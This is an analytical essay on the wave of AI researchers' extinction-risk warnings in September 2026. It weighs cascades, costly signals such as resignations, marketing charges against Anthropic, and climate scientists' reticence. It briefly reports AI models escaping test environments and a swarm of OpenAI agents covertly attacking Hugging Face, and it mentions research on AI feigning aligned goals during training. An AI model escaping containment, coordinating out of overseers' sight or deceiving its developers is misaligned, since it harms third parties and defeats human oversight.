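Several of Hubinger's colleagues backed him up. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". On September 9, Anna Wang, who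 had moved to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, described his fear as "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he and his colleagues really were scared and weren't engaged in "galaxy brained marketing".

Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied to Hubinger's post about three hours later and called the current pace "frankly terrifying". Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board on September 9, wrote that he expected humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies built it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers believe they are building "something that could kill everyone on the planet".

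More testimony followed on September 29, when the non-profit Palisade Research released videos of current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* carries Reuters' account. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI said the leading companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both companies, told Reuters, "It's on me and the rest of the field to be direct."

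### A cascade, new evidence or a bigger audience

There are at least three possible explanations for so many warnings in one month, and each implies something different about what the speakers had thought and said before then.

| Explanation | Private estimates over the summer | Earlier public statements | What changed in September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cascade | Stayed the same | Milder than the speakers' private views | A colleague spoke first |
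| New evidence | Rose | Milder, because the speakers were less worried | Little, since the evidence was already out |
| Bigger audience | Stayed the same | Much the same as in September | The public started listening |

Some of what happened looks like a cascade. Coxon, who spoke first, had already quit Anthropic, so he had less to lose than the people who stayed. Within a day, others had replied to him or to Hubinger, and Wang's remark about her peers suggests that many of them already agreed privately. Zeteo wrote that the replies read as though the researchers "had been holding it in".

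The earlier public record of the best-known speakers doesn't fit, because they hadn't been holding it in:

- Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC on September 9 that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. He had left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risk, and had since publicly put it at 10 to 20%.
- Christiano gave no number in September. In 2023 he had publicly put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.
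- Dario Amodei called on the industry that month to "pace the frontier". In 2025 he had told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Hubinger had also long worried in public about losing control of AI. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), on which he was lead author, described how an AI system might pretend to share its developers' goals during training. But describing a mechanism is much less blunt than giving a probability of extinction.

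The heads of the companies had also signed a public warning three years earlier. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on extinction. Sam Altman signed it after his Senate testimony, as did Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who ran Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Hinton. The statement gave no probability, so someone with a private estimate of 1% could have signed it as honestly as someone at 50%. But an employee whose chief executive had signed it would have had little reason to think she couldn't mention extinction.

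In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatures and Nolan more than 1,300. The letter was about pacing, so it didn't reveal anyone's estimate of extinction risk, but researchers could see from it that a great many of their colleagues were worried. This was about six weeks before Coxon resigned. If pluralistic ignorance had been keeping researchers quiet, the letter should have done much to end it.

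There may still have been pressure to keep quiet on the narrower question of how prepared employers were. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" was roughly in line with his own chief executive's. It was probably more awkward for him to write that his employer had no plan for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. A cascade explains this sort of candour about employers better than it explains the extinction estimates.

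There was also new evidence that summer. OpenAI's models had coordinated to escape a secure test environment and attack the AI company Hugging Face without their developers noticing, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that models at Anthropic and Meta had also escaped their test environments. Marks cited such hacks in his thread. Such incidents can justify a higher risk estimate without being conclusive. If a researcher put the risk of catastrophe at 10% at the start of the summer, and thought such incidents twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, she should have put it at about 18% by the end.

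VandeHei and Allen had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked". This fits a gradual rise in private estimates, which a pure cascade wouldn't produce. But evidence from July can't explain why so many people spoke within about a day of each other in September. Coxon's post explains the timing with or without a cascade, because millions of people were suddenly asking whether he was right. A researcher might answer that question without having been afraid to raise it before.

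The most obvious change was the size of the audience. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million for a very similar post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Majorities of Americans had also begun opposing data centers in early 2026, so more people were ready to believe the worst about AI companies.

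An availability cascade may have taken place among these readers. Lichtenberg applies this idea, which comes from Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. The claim can be true or false, so the huge readership of Coxon's post doesn't make him more credible than Leike or Sharma.

Any cascade among the researchers was small. Zeteo listed nine people, including Coxon, while over a thousand had signed the July letter. On this evidence, new incidents and a bigger audience explain most of the episode. Coxon's post probably affected when people spoke and how bluntly they wrote about their employers, but there is little sign that it led people to disclose extinction estimates that the whole field had been hiding.

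Coxon's own explanation for why researchers carry on doesn't depend on silence either. As Stanciuc summarises it, they see the hazards clearly but continue because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. People in a race like this may all know that they agree and still not dare to slow down, whereas people in pluralistic ignorance can change course once they discover that they agree.

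### Where doubt is the awkward opinion

Kuran's theory can equally explain why people overstate their concern. Suppose ten researchers at a safety-minded company each privately put the risk at 1%, but each believes that the other nine think it is 20%. Nobody wants to seem complacent, so they all say "10%" over lunch. A colleague who resigns and reports that everyone he knows is afraid would be wrong about their beliefs, even though he is truthfully reporting what he heard.

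This possibility affects how much weight to give Coxon's and Wang's testimony about their peers. A researcher talking to a worried colleague is also speaking to an audience. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as more alert to the danger than OpenAI's, and a doubter would have the most reason to keep quiet at a company with that reputation. In Braghieri's experiment, independents and Republicans shifted their answers most, and they were less aligned with the dominant views on campus. People at such a company may therefore overestimate how much their colleagues agree with them.

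The September replies could give the same false impression. Imagine that 100 employees read Coxon's post, and that 30 of them put the risk above 10% while the other 70 put it below 1%. If six of the 30 post their agreement and the 70 stay silent because they don't want to seem unconcerned about human extinction that week, the public sees six experts and no dissent. People outside the companies had less reason to hold back. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts thought the summer's incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic.

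The same company can also discourage staff both from urging caution and from saying they doubt the danger. The researchers in Palisade's videos said that AI companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. An employee might therefore find it easy to say that AI could kill everyone but much harder to say that her team should stop work, while a colleague who thinks the danger is remote might say nothing.

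People who change jobs provide a rough test of which pressure is stronger. Researchers should give higher risk estimates after leaving an employer that discourages talk of catastrophe, and lower ones after leaving an employer that discourages doubt. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, which suggests that working there had discouraged him from doing so. Turner's case is less clear because, although he spoke up three months after leaving DeepMind, he also wrote that preventing the catastrophe had been "literally my day job", so his colleagues presumably knew what he thought.

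## Costly warnings and the charge of marketing

Anyone can say that AI frightens them, but giving up a good job over the danger is harder to fake, because most people who weren't frightened would rather keep the job. The economist Michael Spence worked out when such an act is informative in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using the example of workers who pay for an education.

In his example, some workers produce goods worth 1 and others produce goods worth 2, but employers can't tell them apart. Education teaches nothing useful. A year of it costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker, who finds it easier, 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. Less able workers don't enrol, because they would spend 1.5 to raise their pay by 1. Able workers spend only 0.75, so they enrol, and employers who trust the diploma turn out to be right.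 If employers asked for only half a year, everyone would enrol, and if they asked for three years, nobody would, so they would learn nothing in either case.

An act is therefore evidence of a belief only if someone without the belief would not gain overall by doing it, even if the act requires a large sacrifice.

### Resigning over a danger

Suppose a researcher can warn the public credibly only by resigning, and that she loses equity worth E if she does. An insincere warner would gain A from the attention, in speaking fees, followers and perhaps a book. A sincere one would gain H from being heard, meaning the most money she would give up for it. The resignation separates them if E is more than A but less than H. With A at $0.5 million and H at $3 million:

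| Equity lost by resigning | Insincere warner | Sincere warner | What a resignation tells the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.2 million | Resigns | Resigns | Nothing about sincerity |
| $2 million | Stays | Resigns | The warner means it |
| $5 million | Stays | Stays | Nobody resigns |

The last row matters for AI companies, whose shares have made many employees rich. If staying is worth $5 million, even employees who are sincerely alarmed may stay, so a lack of resignations is weak evidence that they aren't alarmed. After the huge response to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the next person to resign may also hope for a similar audience, and would therefore have to forfeit more money to show that they are sincere.

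A 10% chance of doom cuts the expected value of $2 million only to $1.8 million, so the chance of not living to spend the money makes it only slightly easier for a sincere warner to give up. If sincere and insincere warners gained the same amount from speaking, losing $2 million would separate them only if that amount were between $1.8 million and $2 million. A sincere warner could also spend some of the money before the disaster, which would narrow this range. She stands out mainly because she gains more from being heard, unlike the able workers in Spence's example, who stand out because the signal is easier for them to acquire.

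That gain depends on how likely she thinks a catastrophe is and what she thinks a warning would achieve. A researcher who puts the risk at 50% but expects everyone to ignore her has little reason to resign, while a colleague who puts it at 5% may resign immediately if she thinks Congress is about to vote. Readers can't infer a researcher's risk estimate from her resignation without knowing what she expected her warning to achieve.

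A sacrifice also cannot show that a warning is accurate. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that Judgment Day would come on May 21. Nobody could reasonably doubt that he believed the prediction, which turned out to be false.

People who resign may also be less accurate because they are unrepresentative. In a group of 100 honest employees with ambiguous evidence, 90 might put the risk at 5% and ten at 50%. If only those ten care enough to leave, the public hears 50% from people who have proved their sincerity, although the average estimate of all 100 is 9.5%. The ten might still be right, but listeners would have to judge that from their evidence rather than their resignations.

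### Hinton and Kokotajlo

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, he said the company had acted very responsibly. His departure was a fairly weak financial signal. He was 75, he mentioned his age as another reason for leaving, and Google had paid $44 million for his three-person company a decade earlier. His pay in his last years there isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much he gave up by leaving.

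But he did give up something other than money when he told The New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work, which is an unpleasant thing for a scientist to say if he doesn't believe it. He was also already one of the most famous people in his field, so he needed attention less than most people. His case is hard to explain as marketing, because he had just left a company that sells AI.

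Daniel Kokotajlo's case is closer to Spence's model because he faced an explicit price. He worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In its exit papers, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company and threatened those who refused with the loss of equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. The New York Times valued his equity at about $1.7 million, and he said it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

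In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on the terms. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released former employees from them, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. This doesn't weaken the signal, because when he decided, he expected to lose them. In June he told The New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. Even at that estimate, the equity's expected value to him would have been about $0.5 million.

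Employees who signed the terms may also have had criticisms. Suppose ten employees leave with criticisms, but only one would give up $1.7 million to be heard. The other nine sign, and the public hears from one critic and assumes the rest had no complaints. OpenAI's reversal made it cheaper for those nine to talk, but it also made talking a weaker signal, because someone who resigns today gives up future pay and unvested shares but may keep everything already earned.

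If people can show that they believe in the danger by leaving, those who stay might seem not to believe in it. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes an outsider's reaction: these people sincerely believe that AI could destroy the world, "and they're still going full speed ahead". The blogger Scott Alexander coined the term SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", for a position he opposes. It holds that companies which fear catastrophe should stop regardless of what their rivals do, and that their worried employees should quit. Alexander prefers a global pause, but if that fails he wants careful companies to stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safer.

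Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that people who quit and raise the alarm do get heard. Buterin, Alexander and Mowshowitz all think the employees' fear is real, but they disagree about what a frightened person should do. An employee's decision to stay is therefore evidence of disbelief only if that employee thinks leaving would help.

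### The case that the warnings sell something

Companies can't resign, and their warnings are easier to explain by self-interest. Several critics think that AI companies announce a higher risk than they believe in because it pays. The full argument needs four premises:

1. A warning that AI could end the world also tells customers and investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful.
2. The company gains more from this impression, or from the rules that frightened politicians pass, than it loses by scaring people.
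3. The rules it asks for would burden its rivals more than itself.
4. Its leaders privately think the risk is lower than they announce.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, said in 2023 that large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, or getting rules written in their own favour. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". All three critics had interests of their own. LeCun's employer gave away its models and stood to lose from licensing requirements, and Sacks was defending a government that opposed strict rules.

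The best evidence that danger attracts attention is from 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because people might misuse it. Newspapers around the world covered a model that few of them would otherwise have noticed. OpenAI released the full version nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Quartz read an essay that Amodei published in January 2026 as partly "a positioning statement". The phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which suits a threat and a sales pitch about equally well, appears in the essay 12 times.

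Critics also have evidence that some leaders don't act on their warnings. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that same month. In Senate testimony in May 2023, Altman proposed that the government license powerful models. A month later Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releases would be "disastrous". This change makes his earlier testimony harder to take at face value, but it also weakens the capture theory, because a company that wanted licences to shut out competitors would be expected to keep supporting them.

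The premise that leaders privately believe in a lower risk is the only one that concerns a gap between public statements and private estimates, and it has the least evidence. People can profit from a warning that is true and that they believe, as a locksmith might when warning about burglars. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes one of the more careful cases against Anthropic and does not rely on this premise. He thinks Amodei believes what he says, though he won't grant the same to Altman or Musk, and he objects that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". If Karpf is right, Amodei's public and private estimates could be the same.

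### Why a marketer might choose another message

The usual reply to the charge of marketing is that warning about human extinction is a strange way to sell software. Such warnings invite regulation and give ordinary people a reason to oppose the data centres that AI companies need. Oil companies and cigarette makers, by contrast, spent decades playing down the risks of their products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei complains that his company has been accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture for talking about risk.

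This reply is more convincing about politicians than about customers. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race in September 2026, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares, so years of warnings evidently hadn't driven its customers away. A bank that buys a coding assistant may care very little about extinction. The political losses are easier to see. President Donald Trump described the calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). A company that mainly wanted favours from that government would have done better to say nothing.

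Many of the warnings are also older than the businesses. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligence in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, and Altman published his blog post in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. The evidence for Amodei is weaker. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before Anthropic. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he co-wrote that year, was mostly about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase.

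Early statements like these are good evidence that the belief wasn't invented to sell a product. They are less useful for judging how high someone's estimate is now. A founder who thought the risk was 5% in 2015 could still say 25% today because a higher number gets more attention.

Another reply is that most large technology firms don't warn of extinction. If such warnings sold products, Amazon and Nvidia should be issuing them too, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has publicly disagreed with Amodei about the dangers. However, a company known for safety can attract customers and researchers because its competitors don't talk that way, and Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for some responsible practice. So warnings could still help Anthropic, even though the silence of other firms rules out the idea that they help every company.

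### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

On September 12, 2026, within a week of Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

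His plan had three parts. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first part, and the measures that would slow it down depended on other companies and governments.

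An offer to slow down if others do has a low expected cost when the others will probably refuse. Suppose a slowdown would cost Anthropic $10 billion. With a 5% chance that everyone agrees, the offer has an expected cost of $0.5 billion, and a company that didn't believe in the danger might well pay that for a reputation as the responsible one. With a 50% chance, the expected cost is $5 billion, and the offer is much stronger evidence that the company believes in the danger.

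The chance of a slowdown probably rose that day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) reports that Altman promised to take in evaluators too, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis thought the direction correct but said that the "details need working through". But it was unclear whether antitrust law would let competitors coordinate, and Trump opposed the idea. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told TechRadar in *Pacing The Frontier* that he had been leaning towards thinking such calls "purely performative", but then decided that whether they were almost didn't matter while the United States and China both refused to slow down.

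A sincere company might make the same conditional offer. If Anthropic stopped alone and OpenAI carried on, Anthropic would lose its lead and the world might be no safer. Downes (2026), commenting on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports the company's statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. The public therefore can't tell from the condition whether the company is sincere.

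Geoffrey Irving proposes an intermediate step in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). A company could stop its research on more capable models, move those staff to safety work and products, and resume the research if no other company followed. It would lose only part of its lead. A company that merely liked the publicity would be unlikely to try this, so even a pause of a few months would be a much better signal than an essay.

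Anthropic has offered less on its own. In his November follow-up, Amodei proposed a law that would bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve later models for perhaps its first 60 to 90 days. Without such a law, Anthropic would wait 14 days as an experiment. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would lead to a point of no return. The 14-day waits would then add up to 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under Amodei's proposed law. Häggström thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

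A promise to embed evaluators could be riskier, especially for a company with something to hide. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. They might discover that the company's safeguards were weak or that it had exaggerated its models' powers. Karpf doubts that they would stay independent. He predicts that those on ordinary salaries would soon be applying for jobs at Anthropic, while those on Anthropic's salaries would depend on the people they were judging. He also quotes a critic who notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. An insincere company risks less by inviting evaluators in if it can easily remove them.

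Karpf's simplest point is that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic kept preparing its public offering, while OpenAI said it would hold off on its own for the year as it continued its safety efforts. Delaying a sale worth tens of billions of dollars looks like a costly signal, and by this measure OpenAI did more than Anthropic, which had called for the slowdown. But a company may delay a sale because it expects a bad price, and one that thinks safety requires staying ahead of competitors has a sincere reason to raise money. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is true of some decisions but not others.

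The follow-up essay's position on regulation fits the marketing theory poorly. A company that wanted convenient rules would ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield compliant companies from lawsuits. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that a federal law should be mainly a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance shouldn't protect a company from liability. Karpf answers that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would mainly burden others. Both can be true, since a company may favour rules that are good for the public and easier for itself.

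### The charge from China

Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that an editorial in the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A foreign ministry spokesman spoke of "fearmongering". In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports a commercial version of the charge from Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

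Chip controls would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. They would also appeal to someone who sincerely feared a race, because a country with a long lead can slow down and still stay ahead. The request fits either motive. China's officials also have an interest, since they want the chips, and their complaint is mostly about what Amodei would do to China. He could be exaggerating the danger of a Chinese lead while being sincere in what he says about AI.

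The controls do affect how seriously to take his offer of global coordination. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If so, China is more likely to refuse an invitation to slow down when it comes with a plan to widen America's lead, and he risks less by making the offer. But Salib also thinks the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI industry to get China to agree to mutual limits, so the same controls could be a bargaining tool.

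American critics made the opposite accusation, that Amodei was helping China. The title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sums up their view, and Trump warned that a slowdown could let China overtake the United States. Amodei pleased neither government, which suggests that he was not marketing to one at the other's expense.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

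Either a sincere company or a calculating one could have published the essay. The company's later behaviour is a better test, because some actions would be much more likely from one than from the other.

| Observation | Which explanation it favours |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic holds back a profitable model for months while rivals release theirs | Sincere warning |
| It keeps warning after the warnings lose it major customers or contracts | Sincere warning |
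| Rivals and governments accept its terms, and it then finds reasons not to slow down | Marketing |
| Its lobbyists privately seek rules that spare Anthropic and burden its rivals | Bid for favourable regulation |
| Its leaders' confidential risk estimates are well below their public ones | Deliberate overstatement |

Confidential estimates would be the most direct evidence, because they bear on what the leaders believe and not just on what they would gain. One comparison is available on a related question. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 was, if anything, more modest than its confidential one about how much its models were speeding up its research. The marketing theory predicts the opposite, because a company that used danger to advertise its models' power should have exaggerated the speedup in public. But this is only one comparison, and it concerns how capable the models are,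 not how likely they are to cause a catastrophe.

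## Understating risk for scientific or public-spirited reasons

A scientist with no financial interest in a technology may still publicly state a lower risk than she privately estimates. Professional norms may keep her from presenting as a finding something she only thinks probable, or she may expect a frank answer to do more harm than good. These motives are better than protecting a share price, but they can leave the public just as badly informed.

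### What a 95% standard leaves out

Suppose familiar reactors average two coolant leaks a year, and an engineer counts five in a new design's first year under observation. If the new design were no worse than the old one, chance alone would produce five or more leaks in 5.3% of years. Many journals accept a finding only if chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time, a threshold loosely called 95% confidence. She therefore reports "no statistically significant increase".

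Her private estimate may be very different. If she initially saw a 50% chance that the new design leaks twice as often as the old one and a 50% chance that it leaks just as often, five leaks should raise the first probability to 81%. A colleague who started at 10% should end up at 32%. People often misread the 5.3% as the chance that the design is fine.

A planner can spend $5 million on stronger valves, which would prevent $100 million of damage if the new design leaks twice as often. He should fit them if the chance of the higher leak rate is above 5%. The engineer's estimate is 16 times that threshold, but the planner reads that there was no significant increase and doesn't fit the valves. Mistakes like this would be common, because the journal's test counts an increase as significant only if there are at least six leaks in a year, and a design that really leaks twice as often has that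 many in only about 21% of years.

Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that the amount depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should demand more evidence to declare a drug free of a lethal poison than to declare a batch of belt buckles sound. Rudner thought it would be instructive to know how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

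Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and let the planner decide, which would solve the problem with the valves. Rudner had anticipated this answer. An engineer who reports 81% has accepted the claim that the probability is 81%, and she had to decide when to stop checking it. But a planner would still be much better off with her 81%, or even her colleague's 32%, than with "no significant increase". Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* similarly argues that people can act on climate change without knowing exactly how dangerous three or four degrees of warming would be.

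Heather Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that the harm from a mistake may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but it can't itself be evidence. So the engineer may warn people at a probability of 50% because leaks are dangerous, but she may not raise her estimate to 90% for that reason. Even an honest warning can overstate the risk if the audience expects a different standard of evidence. If she announces that "this design leaks more" as soon as the probability passes 5%, a reader used to scientific journals will think she is nearly certain.

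The usual standard for dismissing a hypothesis is especially unsuitable for ruling out a catastrophe. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that researchers routinely dismiss a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right. But he considered even a one in a million chance of wrongly dismissing the hypothesis that an experiment will destroy the Earth "far from negligible".

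### Reticence about sea level

The NASA climate scientist James Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, describes how a lawyer for car manufacturers questioned him in a case against California's air regulator. Hansen had said that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. The lawyer challenged him to name one glaciologist who agreed publicly. Hansen couldn't do so on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern in his conversations and emails with glaciologists.

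Hansen thinks that scientific training encourages this caution, and that journals more readily accept papers full of caveats. He also suspects that warnings hurt careers. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate and raise sea level by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that such scientists got funding more easily. After Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his research.

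Hansen's best evidence of a gap comes from a conference in the late 1980s, after he had told Congress that human-caused warming was under way. Participants told the journalist Richard Kerr that in a "secret ballot" most of them would say the greenhouse warming was probably there. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". Nobody held the ballot, so this is testimony about colleagues' views, much like Jacob Coxon's about Anthropic. It is more convincing, though, because the participants were describing their own reluctance to speak.

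Hansen's forecast is a reason not to assume that the bolder expert is right. As an example, he supposed that melting ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea level in the decade from 2005 and that this amount would double every decade, for a total of about five metres this century. He couldn't prove the doubling time but was confident that it was far better than assuming a steady rise. In the late 2010s the ice sheets were adding about 1 millimetre a year, half the rate in his example.

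In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres. In 2021 it projected a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 if emissions are very high, and said it couldn't rule out a rise approaching two metres. The cautious 2007 projection now looks too low, but an estimate of five metres looks like a much larger error.

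### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists have been "erring on the side of least drama", because they demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. If scientists feared only being wrong, they would overestimate dangers about as often as they underestimated them.

In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. In 2007 Arctic summer sea ice shrank below the panel's worst-case projection. None of the panel's projections had allowed for the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

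The sea-level projection of 2007 shows how a strict standard of proof can mislead readers. The panel's scientists knew that their ice-sheet models were unreliable. According to Brysse and colleagues, they considered making rough estimates by simpler methods or presenting their figures as a probable lower bound. They instead left out any future acceleration in ice flow, and said so. Richard Alley, a lead author, explained that "we don't know enough to give an answer". But readers took 18 to 59 centimetres as the full estimate, and Hansen complained that the press reported a reduced forecast. Presenting the figures as a lower bound would have met the same standard of proof and probably misled fewer people.

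Scientists also remember the criticism that follows a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry behind the warning was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared that spring, though a large one opened in 2011. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf to create panic, and a NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

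Most of this evidence shows that forecasts were too low, but the forecasters may have believed them, so it doesn't show a gap between public statements and private estimates. Interviews by Brysse and colleagues are more relevant. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that for many of the IPCC's scenarios, scientists' best guesses were "actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, who had contributed to two IPCC reports, thought that every report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. These are only two people's recollections, so they are weak evidence about thousands of scientists.

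Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons cover only a small share of all climate projections. Some comparisons also overlap, because melting ice sheets raise sea level, so the same error is counted twice. They note that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted too much warming. The panel's 2013 report found that 111 of 114 model runs showed more warming between 1998 and 2012 than occurred. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 older temperature projections and found that 10 matched observations, or 14 after correcting for actual greenhouse gas emissions.

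Other scientists reject the broader charge. A *New York Times* essay claimed that climate scientists had badly underestimated the problem. Alexis Berg, a Harvard scientist, replied on Science Feedback, which asks researchers to check news articles, that climate scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. The least-drama thesis is therefore fairly convincing about ice and sea level, but weak about temperature.

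Politics can't be the whole explanation if the thesis is right. Brysse and colleagues found similar resistance among geologists to the idea that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, though no industry had a stake in the answer and nobody was going to accuse them of alarmism.

### Particle colliders and the word "zero"

Public relations in particle physics is a clearer case of experts choosing an estimate for its effect on the audience. In 1999 a reader asked *Scientific American* whether the RHIC, a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it wouldn't, but he mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. He called such a disaster "not plausible". After the London *Sunday Times* reported that the machine could destroy the Earth, Brookhaven announced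 that there was "no chance" of this, according to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (1999).

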